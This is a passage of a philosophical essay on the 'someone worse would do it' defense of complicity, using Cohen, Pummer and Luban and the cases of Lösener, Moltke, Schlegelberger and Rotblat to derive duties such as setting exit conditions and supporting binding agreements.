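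Pummer's own solution is to deny that you ought to do nothing if you aren't going to save both. He imagines one button that saves a hundred children and another that saves the same hundred and also stops another child from losing a foot. You will die in agony whichever button you press, so you may refuse to press either. Pressing the first button is wrong, because it needlessly costs a child a foot. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the better button that he must let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that such a person may press either the first button or neither.

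With more options, the rule applies again each time you rule out the best one. If you could save one, two or three children at the same cost, you should save three or none. If you won't save all three, you may save two or none, but not just one.

These permissions, which Pummer calls conditional, depend on what you yourself are going to do, whereas George's permission to take the job depends on what his rival would do. Permissions that depend on your own conduct are a much weaker defense. A murderer who could kill brutally or gently ought to kill gently if he is going to kill at all. It doesn't follow that he ought to kill gently, because he ought not to kill anyone. If George turns down the safest project and takes the next safest, he has done better than he might have, but he can't justify that choice by citing his own refusal to take the safest one.

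### Rivals the actor has created

Cohen makes a similar point about people who use their own choices as premises. His example is a simple argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay him.

So the parents should pay.

This argument could be good advice from a family friend. When the kidnapper makes it, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he can't use it to justify himself, because he makes the second premise true. Cohen thinks the kidnapper's wrong is mainly in making that premise true, not in stating it. Stating it might even help the parents if they didn't know how to get their child back.

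Cohen was mainly interested in taxes. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, then Britain's chancellor, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. One argument for keeping the lower rate was that talented people would work less if it went back up, which would leave the poor worse off. Cohen doesn't dispute the prediction. If it is right, poor people have a reason to accept the lower rate, because they can't change how the rich behave. But the rich can't treat their own behaviour as a fact beyond their control. Unless they claim to deserve the money, they need another reason to give a poor person who asks why they would work less. He noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay liked to say "Academics will go abroad", not "We'll go abroad".

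People who use the replaceability defense usually escape this criticism because the replacement is someone else. George did nothing to make his rival willing to work on nerve gas. But some people and companies create their own replacements. Suppose a British arms company licenses a missile design to a factory abroad that will sell to anyone. When MPs ask the company to stop exporting the missile, it replies that the factory would fill the orders. This is true only because the company renews the licence every year. The company is therefore in the kidnapper's position, and it should cancel the licence.

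The case is harder if the factory has learned to build the missile without a licence. Cohen asks whether people are unable to make a premise false or merely unwilling, and the company can no longer make this one false. If it stops exporting, the factory really will sell more missiles. There may be a good case for letting the company carry on, but the company shouldn't talk as if it had nothing to do with the factory. It made money by creating the danger it now claims to be reducing, so it should at least do what it can to limit the factory's sales.

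Rival sellers can also make each other's excuses true. Britain says that France would sell the arms if it didn't, France says the same of Britain, and both may be right. But the two countries couldn't make this excuse together unless a third seller would supply the buyer, because each one's excuse depends on the other's willingness to sell.

Cohen imagines a large band of kidnappers, each of whom could truthfully say that his leaving would make little or no difference. He thinks this doesn't justify what any of them does, though each may be less responsible than a kidnapper who works alone. People in the Bonn charity groups were in a similar position when they took the money, since each could point to the others. The comparison is most convincing when applied to the group as a whole, which can't blame anyone else. A single seller can't change the outcome by refusing, and the most useful thing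 he can do may be to persuade the others to stop with him.

### The duties that follow from each premise

The argument that Blair left his listeners to complete had five premises. Cohen's argument adds another that users of the defense rarely mention.

| Premise | Duty | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The actor could refuse | Stay able to leave | Signing a ten-year contract with a penalty too large to pay |
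| Someone else would take the place | Find out before starting, and check again as things change | Staying for years without asking whether anyone else still wants the job |
| The replacement would do at least as much harm | Do no more harm than the replacement would, and choose the least harmful way of working that costs no more | Taking the more dangerous of two equally paid projects |
| Refusing would cost the actor something | Look for harmless work, and take it if it is just as good | Turning down an equally good job at a dye factory |
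| Taking part is wrong only if refusing would lead to less harm | Count all the harm on both sides | Counting the replacement's zeal but ignoring the actor's greater skill |
| The actor did not create the replacement | Avoid creating worse rivals, and undo the damage where possible | Licensing a weapon to a careless factory, then citing the factory's sales |

The defense permits someone to do harmful work only while certain facts are true. They therefore have a duty to stay able to leave, so that they can stop if those facts change.

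The duty to look for other work matters most in the no-difference version, where the main reason for taking part is what the actor would lose by refusing. In the lesser-evil version, George might still have a reason to turn down the dye factory.

### George after he takes the job

George starts out in a good position, with reliable evidence about a rival he did nothing to create.

In George's first year, the director offers him two projects at the same salary. One would make a nerve gas last longer in the open air, and the other would develop a treatment for soldiers who have breathed it. The treatment could also do harm, because an army that had a good one might be more willing to use the gas, so George has to think about how the army would use each result. Suppose he decides that the treatment project is less dangerous but finds it very dull. His boredom counts against that project, but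 it is too weak a reason to help make nerve gas last longer.

By his third year at the laboratory, George hasn't heard about his rival for some time, so he telephones the older chemist and learns that the rival now works for a paint manufacturer. If the laboratory has other applicants who would do at least as much harm, George may still have a defense. If there are no such applicants, he is adding to the harm by staying. His poverty may excuse his staying for a while, but it doesn't make it permissible again.

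Suppose there are other keen applicants and George stays. The following year he hires an assistant. One candidate is competent but lazy, and the other is brilliant and fascinated by nerve gas. George chooses the brilliant one because she will make his own work easier. Two years later he wants to leave but tells himself he can't, because she would take over and work twice as fast.

George is right about what would happen if he left, but he could have prevented it by hiring the lazy candidate. Now he should try to move his assistant to harmless research. If he can't, the people the gas might hurt may still be safer if he stays, but he is responsible for having made their safety depend on him.

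None of this depends on anything George has said. But he may also owe something to the older chemist, who recommended him partly to slow the research down. If George agreed to do that and later changes his mind, he should tell the older chemist, who could have looked for someone else. George doesn't owe his wife the same explanation unless he has made her the same promise.

### Does a consequentialist need these duties?

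A strict consequentialist will find most of this unnecessary. On that view, George's only duty is to do whatever leads to the best results, and he had that duty before he heard of the laboratory. Telephoning the older chemist and hiring the lazy assistant are just ways of carrying it out.

That is a fair point about theory, but it doesn't make George's life any easier, because a strict consequentialist gives no special weight to the sacrifices a duty requires of him. As Pummer notes, act consequentialists avoid Horton's puzzle by denying that you may do nothing while the children die. They would also want George to choose the safer project even if it paid less, as long as the harm it prevented outweighed the loss to his family. Anyone who says that selling arms is wrong only if refusing would lead to less harm has accepted much the same standard, and can't object when others apply it to the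 rest of his conduct.

A consequentialist would dispute that George has a special duty to deal with the assistant because he trained her. Once he has trained her and can't undo it, the only question for a consequentialist is what he should do now. The fact that he created the problem matters only if it helps predict the future, such as whether he will do it again. So the objection still has force against this duty. Most people think that creating a danger gives you a special duty to deal with it, but a consequentialist already rejects many widely held views.

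### Do the duties drive out better people?

Duties also make a job less attractive. If George has to take dull projects and choose lazy assistants, he may turn the job down, and then his rival gets it. This should worry anyone who would prefer George to the rival.

How much it matters depends on how many people the duties put off. Suppose the duties reduce the harm that someone like George does from 90 units to 60, and that a rival who does 100 replaces everyone who leaves. The duties make things worse only if the share of people who leave is greater than

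(harm without the duties − harm with them) ÷ (replacement's harm − harm with the duties)

Here that is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. If the duties reduced the harm only to 88 units, the limit would be 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. So the objection is strongest against duties that are a nuisance but prevent little harm.

Some of the duties would hardly burden George. Having to choose a safer project with the same pay and hours, or to make a phone call, is unlikely to drive him away. Under Pummer's solution, he doesn't have to hand the post to his rival if he does fall short of his duties. He may do the next best thing, but he is still wrong not to do better.

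It also matters who makes the objection. An official writing rules for the laboratory should take it seriously. But when George makes it, he is in the same position as Cohen's rich people. He is saying that others shouldn't insist on these duties, because if they do, he will leave and the research will go faster. His critics could reply that he shouldn't leave, because they are going to insist and his leaving would speed up the research. Cohen describes a similar stand-off between generals in Moscow and the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement. Each side could tell the other to give way to avoid bloodshed, while treating its own plans as fixed.

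So George has to explain why he would leave. Cohen accepts that people have a modest right to pursue their own interests and may refuse a burden that would leave them worse off than others. George has poor health and small children, so he could reasonably reject a duty that cost him half his salary, but not one that took an afternoon a year.

Even when George does wrong, other people may have good reason not to drive him out. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) rejects the idea that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if both sides agree to it and benefit. Its subtitle, "Allowing the Wrong, to Do More Good", suggests a way to treat George. A peace campaigner could think he was wrong to choose the more dangerous project and still not want him sacked, because his rival would be worse. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful about penalties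 and expensive rules, but it doesn't show that George has no duties.

### What about rivals who offer no defense?

It may seem unfair that George has all these duties while his rival, who has never tried to justify himself, appears to have none.

The rival owes more than George does. George's duties are conditions on his permission to take part, and the rival has no such permission. If the rival took the job, he would do 100 units of harm where George would have done 90, so he can't say that his replacement would be just as bad. He should stay away from the laboratory. Escaping George's conditions doesn't improve his moral position, any more than having no licence to renew improves an unlicensed driver's. If he does take the job, he should still do as little harm as he can, just as the murderer in Pummer's example should kill gently.

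Someone who does harmful work gains little by keeping quiet about why. Cohen accepts that people who refuse to justify themselves may still have a good justification. But if they refuse because they think they owe nobody an explanation, Cohen says they are asking to be treated as if they were Martians, whose behaviour we might prepare for without expecting to talk to them about it.

The complaint still has some practical force. Critics can check George's claims and expose any that are false, but his rival has given them nothing to check. A chemist who notices this may decide it is safer never to explain himself. Critics can reduce the advantage of silence by asking everyone in the laboratory the same questions, including those who have never offered a defense.

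## Must the actor do less harm than its replacement, and when must it quit?

Many officials have stayed in bad jobs because they thought someone worse would replace them. Anyone who justifies staying this way must do less harm than the successor would, because the justification depends on it. People doing such a job find it hard to tell whether they meet that condition. At Nuremberg, judges convicted a man even though they accepted that his successor was worse.

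### Arendt's case for going home

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, a German Jew who fled the country in 1933, thought that people who stay to prevent something worse usually deceive themselves. Luban sets out her argument and tests it against the cases of two lawyers who worked for the Third Reich.

Arendt had expected brutality from the storm troopers, but she was shocked by how quickly her own friends adapted. In its first twenty months, the Nazi regime took control of the civil service, trade associations, sports clubs and even choirs. Their members had to decide whether to stay, and most did. Some said that leaving would have been irresponsible because of who would have replaced them.

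Arendt replied that in politics obedience is support, whatever the obedient person privately thinks. She thought that nobody had to be a martyr, and that the Nazi regime would have collapsed if everyone who later claimed to have opposed it had simply stayed at home. She also disliked how talk of responsibility led some Germans after the war to accuse returning refugees, such as the future chancellor Willy Brandt, of having deserted their country when it needed them. And she thought that staying changes people: "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil."

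Her claim about collapse concerns what would happen if everyone left, but each official decides alone. If one clerk goes home, the ministry hires another. Luban makes a similar point when he says that very few people will take her advice. Her warning about forgetting, however, applies to each person whatever the others do.

Luban adds that people who see something alarming check whether others are alarmed. An official who sits calmly at his desk helps persuade his colleagues that nothing terrible is going on. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, said his conscience eased when he saw that nobody at the 1942 Wannsee conference objected to the plan to murder them. This is a problem for the lesser-evil version of the defense, since a decent official probably reassures people more than a fanatic would.

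### What Lösener softened

Bernhard Lösener was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. Late on 13 September 1935, his boss told him to fly to Nuremberg in the morning because Hitler wanted to announce race laws at the party rally there. According to Lösener, officials wrote four drafts in two days and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians doubt parts of this story, and nobody has found the drafts.

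The main dispute was over who counted as a Jew. A 1933 law had expelled people from the civil service for having one Jewish grandparent, and party radicals now wanted one Jewish great-grandparent to be enough. Lösener argued for a narrower definition. The decree that followed in November covered people with at least three Jewish grandparents and half-Jews who practised the religion.

Lösener spent years defending this compromise. He claimed to have protected as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent from the laws. He also said he had saved 20,000 lives by persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, not to deport Jews who were married to non-Jews.

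But he also helped write the decrees that put the laws into effect, and he co-wrote an official commentary on them. After the mass murders began, he drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of all half-Jews. He later called this a horrible compromise meant to save them from death, and said that he and his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, had first made sure that the sterilisations were technically impossible.

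Just before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that the regime had murdered deported German Jews near Riga. He asked for a transfer but kept doing the job for the fifteen months it took. In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive wanted for the plot to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo arrested him for it.

Lösener wrote in his memoir that "a zealous party member in my place" would have brought misfortune to countless more people. Luban accepts the main points of the story but gives five reasons to doubt that Lösener did so much good by staying.

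1. Lösener counted people on registers, not survivors. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them in hiding, and Himmler may have had other reasons for sparing the mixed marriages.
2. If Germany had won the war, the regime would almost certainly have turned on the half-Jews too.
3. Lösener assumed that a zealot would replace him, but Stuckart was partly on his side and might have chosen someone else.
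4. His battles were occasional, and he held the post for ten years. He doesn't say what he did the rest of the time.
5. His presence helped to make the regime look normal.

The third doubt weakens his defense most. If Stuckart would have appointed another cautious civil servant, Lösener's staying made much less difference. Lösener was also unusually well placed to find out, because Stuckart was his boss and he could have asked him.

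If Lösener spent most days on the routine work of persecution, his successor would have done that work too. The fourth doubt therefore affects the comparison between them only if Lösener was better at the work, though it affects what he owed the victims either way.

Luban thinks that Arendt's warning about forgetting did not come true in Lösener's case. Lösener had joined the party in 1930 and shared many of its prejudices, but Luban believes that persecution repelled him throughout. This seems a little generous, because in 1935 Lösener was trying to keep half-Jews out of the race laws, and a few years later he was drafting a proposal to sterilise them. He may have had a tactical reason for each step, but the people Arendt described also had reasons for theirs.

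### Moltke and his silent colleagues

Count Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start. In 1939 he joined the Abwehr, the army's intelligence service, which sheltered a number of Hitler's opponents. As an adviser on international law, he spent his working days trying to make the German military obey the law of war.

Moltke's letters to his wife, Freya, describe how he did it. In November 1939 he opposed a plan for economic warfare against the other twenty-five men in the meeting. He lost, went to his chief for support, and had won two days later. The following March he lost another vote, probably about shooting French prisoners, and insisted that his dissent be recorded. An admiral agreed to take it to Hitler, and the next evening an order arrived that adopted Moltke's conclusion. In September 1941 he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German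 soldier killed.

Moltke often failed too. He could not stop Hitler's 1942 order to shoot captured commandos. In 1943 he delayed the conscription of several hundred thousand foreign workers by ten days, and was glad to have saved them that much of their normal lives.

In November 1941 he attacked a decree from Lösener's ministry against the Jews in front of twenty-four other officials and delayed it for a while. When he got back, the official who was really responsible for the matter asked why he had bothered. The official agreed that the measures were catastrophic but said nobody could change them.

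That conversation shows who might have replaced Moltke. Even a man who privately agreed with him could have let the decree through by keeping quiet, and there were plenty of such men. People who use the lesser-evil version of the argument tend to imagine the worst possible successor, but their own colleagues are usually a better guide to who would replace them.

Luban concludes that Moltke contributed nothing to the wrong he was fighting, which Luban takes to be the military's war crimes. If the wrong was the war itself, it is harder to say he contributed nothing. He worked for an intelligence service that helped Germany fight, and in October 1941 he called a report that the Red Army was weaker than feared "excellent news". By the last years of the war, however, he wanted it to end as soon as possible and was trying to contact the Allies.

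Moltke never resigned. The Gestapo arrested him in early 1944 for warning someone about an informer, and the regime executed him a year later.

### Room to act

Luban decides that Arendt's advice is too simple, but he sets strict conditions for ignoring it. An official who stays must keep trying to do some good or to prevent some definite evil, and one who becomes complacent has made the wrong choice.

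The official also needs room to resist, which Luban calls *Spielraum*, German engineers' word for the play between moving parts. Some people have none. When the Reagan administration wanted to let religious universities discriminate by race and keep their tax exemptions, one US government tax lawyer objected that this was illegal, and her superiors fired her immediately. Moltke had a famous name and a sympathetic chief, and he made more room for himself by speaking up. Luban thinks nobody can do this without allies, or at least silent sympathisers. An official who has neither can't soften the harm and should leave.

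Luban suspects that resisting also helps people keep their judgment. Someone who objects in a meeting has to work out the arguments, and would be embarrassed to back down later. This is plausible, but the examples of two men can't prove it. Moltke may have spoken up because his judgment was already firm.

James Thomson, one of the first American officials to resign over the Vietnam War, described in 1968 how people end up saying nothing. An official who wants to stay effective lets today's issue go to have influence over the next one, and when the next one comes he does the same. Thomson called this the "effectiveness trap", a phrase Luban quotes. It stops people from objecting while they are in government, and from resigning and objecting in public.

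Saving influence for later can be sensible. Suppose that objecting today has a 20% chance of preventing 100 units of harm, but would use up all the official's influence. That is worth 20 units on average. There is also a 50% chance that a worse proposal will come along, threatening 300 units, and if he has kept quiet until then he would have a 30% chance of stopping it. Waiting seems to be worth

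0.5 × 0.3 × 300 = 45 units

This assumes that he will speak up when the time comes. If the chance of that is only 40%, waiting is worth 18 units, and he should object today. An official who has already stayed silent on several important issues should probably assume a lower chance.

### When a milder law helps the regime

In *Response*, Bilsky and Davidson (2021) argue that Luban focuses too much on individuals. He asks how many people each lawyer saved, and treats the effect of the lawyer's presence on others as a minor drawback. But authoritarian governments need law because it reassures citizens, officials and foreign investors that the state is rational and follows rules. A lawyer who makes an unjust law milder may save people from it and still make the government stronger.

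They suggest that Lösener's success may have had this effect. A harsher law would have affected many more families and might have provoked a revolt. The narrower law made persecution easier for the public to accept. Moltke's department may also have encouraged Germans to believe that their army was not committing systematic atrocities.

If this is right, a worse replacement can sometimes do less harm, because people resist him. It also means that the people helped and the people harmed are different. Lösener's definition helped people with one or two Jewish grandparents. It did nothing for those with three or four, and if it prevented a revolt, it harmed them.

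Still, Bilsky and Davidson raise the possibility of a revolt only as a question, and there is little reason to think it would have happened. The 100,000 people Lösener claimed to have protected would have suffered while everyone waited for it. An official can reasonably give more weight to people he can protect now than to an uprising he can only hope for. But he shouldn't also do the regime's public relations, as Lösener did when he wrote in a law journal that Hitler meant the laws to begin peaceful relations between Germans and Jews.

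Bilsky and Davidson also discuss Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption in the concentration camps. He is a much better example than Lösener of what Arendt feared. Morgen convinced himself that the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war at Buchenwald was lawful. When he discovered the gas chambers, he considered telling the foreign press. He decided instead that he could do more by staying and prosecuting the men who ran them on corruption charges, but his plan failed.

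Ernst Fraenkel, by contrast, resisted from outside the government, as a private lawyer defending people accused of political offences. The Gestapo might seize a client whom the court had released, so he sometimes advised clients to confess to things they hadn't done, because an ordinary prison was safer than a concentration camp. He also wrote a study of how the Nazi legal system worked and published it abroad in 1941. His career suggests that an official could quit without abandoning the victims, a possibility Lösener omitted when he compared staying with leaving them to a zealot.

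Erica Newland, who worked in the US Justice Department during the first two years of the Trump administration, drew the same lesson about herself. She knew about Lösener's career and, according to Luban, reflected that if she stayed she would have been the kind of official who pushed for exceptions in the Nuremberg Laws and felt that this justified her work. Luban stresses that he is comparing the dilemmas and not the governments. Newland (2021) writes that she read his article with "unsettling, if not surprising, recognition". Political Wire's *Ex-Justice Department Lawyer Apologizes* (2020) quotes a newspaper article in which she apologised and said that she and her colleagues had been complicit however much they pushed back from within.

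### Schlegelberger resigned too late

Franz Schlegelberger was the senior civil servant in Germany's Justice Ministry from 1931, and ran it from January 1941 until he resigned in August 1942. After the war an American court at Nuremberg tried him with other Nazi lawyers.

Schlegelberger argued in his defense that Himmler's police were trying to take over the courts, and that if he had resigned, a worse man would have replaced him. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal agreed that Himmler was attacking the justice system and found "much truth" in Schlegelberger's claim about a successor. Under the next minister, Otto Thierack, the police took over the work of the courts and murdered untold thousands of Jews and political prisoners. The tribunal still rejected the defense and convicted Schlegelberger of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

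The judges' main reason was that Schlegelberger had kept the police out by doing much of their work for them. To stay in Hitler's favour, he and his colleagues used the ministry to persecute Jews and Poles, terrorise occupied countries and destroy political opposition. The full judgment, online at Legal Tools, gives the details. Schlegelberger's draft became the basis of a special criminal law against Poles and Jews, and the courts convicted 61,836 people under it in 1942. He had a Jewish prisoner named Luftgas killed because Hitler asked him to. When a court convicted a policeman of beating a confession out of a farm worker, Schlegelberger cancelled the sentence.

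Schlegelberger also proposed that half-Jews who could have children should choose between sterilisation and deportation, agreeing with a letter from the interior minister, who headed Lösener's ministry. Lösener said that his own letter on sterilisation was a way of protecting half-Jews. If the whole interior ministry was bluffing, Schlegelberger either didn't know that or didn't mind.

The judges also said it was "cold comfort" to the survivors of the courts that the police had killed more people. This is a poor answer to someone who asks only which choice led to fewer deaths, because the people the police would have killed matter too. But the judges were deciding whether Schlegelberger was guilty of crimes, and a man who has an innocent prisoner killed is usually still guilty even if he kept out someone who would have killed ten.

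Another of the judges' reasons resembles Bilsky and Davidson's argument. They thought that corrupting the courts did the state a kind of harm that open atrocities do not. A death sentence from a judge makes a killing look like justice, which a massacre by the police does not.

When the actor quits also matters. Schlegelberger left when the cruelty became too much for him, but the judges who tried him held that "he resigned too late", because the damage was done. They asked why, if judges could kill thousands, the police shouldn't kill tens of thousands. On this view, Schlegelberger had helped to bring about what he feared. He was partly in the position of Cohen's kidnapper, who relies on a fact that he himself has made true.

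Thierack's record is also poor evidence of what would have happened if Schlegelberger had left sooner. It shows what a successor did from 1942, after years of the ministry accustoming everyone to lawless punishment. To justify staying in 1935, Schlegelberger needed to know what a successor would have done then.

The judges also found a contradiction in what the defendants said. According to the transcript at Harvard Law School (1947), several of them said they had stayed in order to hold back Himmler, but also said they had not known what Himmler's men were doing. Both claims can hardly be true, since anyone who stays to hold back someone worse has to know roughly what that person does.

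Fear doesn't explain much of this. *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges* quotes the legal scholar Karl Loewenstein, who wrote in 1948 that no judge who resigned was reported to have been sent to a concentration camp or even to have lost his pension. When Schlegelberger left, Hitler gave him a present of 100,000 marks, and later gave him special permission to spend it on a farm.

Doing less harm than the replacement is not enough. Schlegelberger probably did less harm than Thierack, but convicting him was still right.

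### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, used a related argument and gave it up when its premise failed. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and came to think that the best way to prevent its use was for another country to build one first and threaten to retaliate. The rival was an enemy programme rather than another applicant for his job, but the reasoning was much the same: if good people refused to build the bomb, only worse people would have it.

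*Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, Lizka's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Rotblat decided to work on the atomic bomb. On a visit to Poland, he asked his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein found no mistake in the physics and wouldn't advise him, but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Two days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool, Germany invaded Poland. His wife was still there, and the Nazis later murdered her. Rotblat began work on the bomb that November.

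In early 1944 Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Soon afterwards its director, General Leslie Groves, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late that year American intelligence officers reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that this news made him decide to leave. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his conclusion that "my presence there was no longer justified".

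In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. A few others, including Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, had refused to join.

Rotblat later tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

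Unlike the others, the hope about Japan is a new justification. A physicist who had joined because of Hitler could consistently have stayed because of Japan. But Japan was not about to build a bomb, so the old argument about getting there first didn't apply. Before carrying on, he would have needed to decide whether he would have joined a project to build such a weapon for use against Japan.

Lizka points to some other differences. Rotblat had thought about whether to build a bomb before anyone recruited him, and he was less absorbed in life at Los Alamos. For part of his time there he lived with the family of his British boss, James Chadwick, and he often talked to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was worried about an arms race. Bohr shared this worry with the younger scientists too, but one of them, Robert Wilson, remembered these conversations as mostly playful. Wilson said he only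 really understood what they had been making when he saw the test explosion.

Secrecy also kept Rotblat from setting an example. Security officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family, and they thought he was going home to look for his wife. His real reason might have helped start one of Glover's spirals, but not while it was secret.

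Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb, and he can't have expected it to. Any colleague could have said that he too would change nothing by leaving. But that is the no-difference version of the defense, which people who had joined to beat Hitler had not needed before.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

After studying Rotblat's life, Lizka resolved to list possible reasons for quitting any major project that raises ethical doubts before starting it. The list separates red lines, which would mean definitely leaving, from red flags, which would mean thinking very seriously about leaving. Lizka also suggests sharing the list with someone trusted. Combining this practice with what went wrong in the other cases gives a simple procedure.

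1. Name the harm that the job is supposed to reduce, and the people who would suffer it.
2. Name the likely replacement, and say what that person would do differently.
3. Before starting, write down the exit conditions, meaning the facts that would oblige you to leave.
4. Give the list to someone who gains nothing whether you stay or go, and have that person check it on fixed dates.

The actor needs two kinds of exit condition. Some should describe facts that would make staying useless, such as the replacement taking another job or the last ally leaving. Others should describe things the actor won't do even to keep out someone worse, such as having a prisoner killed, because otherwise the actor could justify anything by pointing to a bad enough rival.

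The actor must be able to change the list, because nobody can foresee everything. But a new reason for staying should be good enough to have justified taking the job, and the actor should tell the checker about it before relying on it. Otherwise people will revise each limit as they reach it. The dates matter because a list can miss a gradual decline in which no single step is dramatic.

The procedure would have changed little for Moltke. He knew what he was trying to prevent, he had his dissent recorded, and he could see how his colleagues behaved.

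It would have helped Lösener most at the second step, by making him ask Stuckart who would get his job. The exit conditions are harder to judge. He might have resolved to leave if the laws stopped protecting anyone. Hitler orally cancelled one of his protective clauses within weeks, and after the pogrom of November 1938 it was plain that legal definitions would not hold back the violence. But his efforts on behalf of people in mixed marriages came after that. If they worked as well as he claimed, more people would have died if he had left in 1938.

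Lösener asked others for advice, and he says his friends and the people he was helping urged him to stay. Their view counts for a lot, as the captives' view does in Jim's case. But they needed a friend in the ministry, so they were not neutral. He also needed to hear from someone who could speak for the Jews his definition left unprotected.

Schlegelberger is the clearest case for exit conditions, because he had more or less stated one. In March 1933 he told Hitler's cabinet that nobody should be punished without a law, and objected to a plan to apply the death penalty retroactively. In 1935 a new rule let judges punish acts no law forbade, and by 1936 he was praising it. In January 1942 he issued a decree that applied the law against Poles and Jews to offences committed before it came into force. If he had made his own principle a condition of staying, he would have left by 1935. Someone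 else might have drafted the law against Poles and Jews, but Schlegelberger would not have, and the regime would have lost the respectability his name gave it.

At Los Alamos, a physicist who had written "I will leave if Germany cannot build a bomb" would have had to decide at the end of 1944 whether to leave. Many would probably have stayed because of the war with Japan. A neutral checker would also have been hard to find, since the work was secret and only people taking part in it could discuss it. Rotblat had consulted Wertenstein before starting the work, while he was still free to do so.

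## Must the actor work for an agreement that binds everyone?

Rotblat could not stop the bomb by leaving Los Alamos alone, but the scientists there might have stopped it by leaving together. People who use the replaceability defense are often in Rotblat's position.

Suppose a dictator wants 100 missiles, and only Britain and France make them. If both are willing to sell, each sells 50. If only one refuses, the other sells all 100, so each can truthfully say that the other would supply the missiles anyway. But if both refused, the dictator would get none, so together they cause all the harm.

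### Two games

Whether the two countries can stop together depends on what each of them wants. Game theorists give each outcome a number, called a payoff, which covers everything the seller cares about, such as money, jobs and conscience. The people the missiles would kill count in the payoffs only as far as the sellers care about them.

| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in an assurance game |
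|---|---|---|
| Both sellers stop | 3 | 3 |
| This seller continues alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| This seller stops alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Britain does better by selling, whether or not France stops. If France stops, selling gives Britain a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if France continues, selling gives it 1 instead of 0. France is in the same position, so both sell and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had stopped. If they promised each other to stop, each would gain by breaking the promise.

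In the assurance game, Britain gets only 2 by selling alone, perhaps because British voters would hate to be the dictator's only supplier. Britain now wants to stop if France stops, and to sell if France sells. If *q* is the probability that France stops, Britain can expect

stopping: 3q

selling: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

so it should stop if *q* is greater than one half. An agreement can therefore last without any enforcement, as long as each country thinks the other will probably keep it.

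In the prisoner's dilemma, selling is always worth 1 more than stopping, however much Britain trusts France. A fine of more than 1 on any country that sells would change that. So in both games an enforced agreement gives each country a payoff of 3 instead of 1, but they would keep an unenforced agreement only in the assurance game.

### Opposing the agreement

Suppose diplomats draft a treaty with inspectors and heavy fines, and Britain opposes it while still saying that France would otherwise make the sales. The excuse no longer applies, because the treaty would stop France as well. Britain may be hoping that France will stop selling even without the treaty and leave it the whole market, which is worth 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. Or Britain may prefer both countries selling missiles to neither selling them, in which case it is in neither game. It then sells because it wants the trade, and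 France's willingness to sell has little to do with its decision.

Britain may also have an honest objection to a particular treaty. The inspectors might be easy to fool, or a third country might take the orders. Someone who relies on the defense can consistently raise such objections, but ought to describe a treaty he would support.

An arms company might reply that it never claimed to want the trade to end, only that its own sales made no difference, and it may freely admit that it sells for the money. That may justify the sales, but it doesn't justify lobbying against the treaty, which is a separate act with its own effects. If the lobbying works, the company has helped keep its rivals in business, which puts it close to the position of Cohen's kidnapper. The company could say that other firms would have killed the treaty without its help, but it would need evidence for that too.

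The lesser-evil version leaves even less room for opposition, since a treaty that stops both sellers also keeps out the worse one.

### Cutting back alone

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that people sometimes have to help bring about an agreement, not just refrain from opposing it. His main example is a shared pasture that will die if herders graze too many animals on it. A herder who adds a sheep gets the whole benefit and bears only a small part of the damage. If there are already 100 animals on the pasture, Johnson's figures imply that a herder who removes one gives up about 100 times what she gets back. A less scrupulous neighbour may then put another sheep in its place.

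No single herder has enough animals to damage the pasture. So the only reason for her to cut back is to prevent overgrazing, and she can't reasonably expect to prevent it by cutting back alone. Johnson concludes that she has no duty to cut back alone. But she does have a duty to promote the common good, and an agreement that limited everyone's animals could save the pasture, so she must work for one and obey it once it exists. For modern environmental problems, the agreements he has in mind are mostly laws and treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

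Johnson admits that everyone may be tempted to leave organising to someone else, but thinks it is more hopeful than cutting back alone. A neighbour's sheep can eat the grass that a herder saves, but he can't take away the results of her organising. She can also talk to him, whereas a herder who just removes a sheep tells the others very little.

Johnson takes a similar view of companies. He doesn't expect a firm to adopt costly environmental protections by itself, because it might lose business to competitors that don't. But he thinks firms deserve condemnation if they oppose rules that would hold all competitors to the same requirements.

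His claim that acting alone is fruitless applies better to small users than to large ones. The report cited in *Finch* found that rivals replace only part of the oil that a region leaves undeveloped. A company that gives up a large field therefore still prevents a lot of oil from being burned. Such a company should support a treaty, but it can't claim that its other actions would make no difference.

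### Acting alone as a signal

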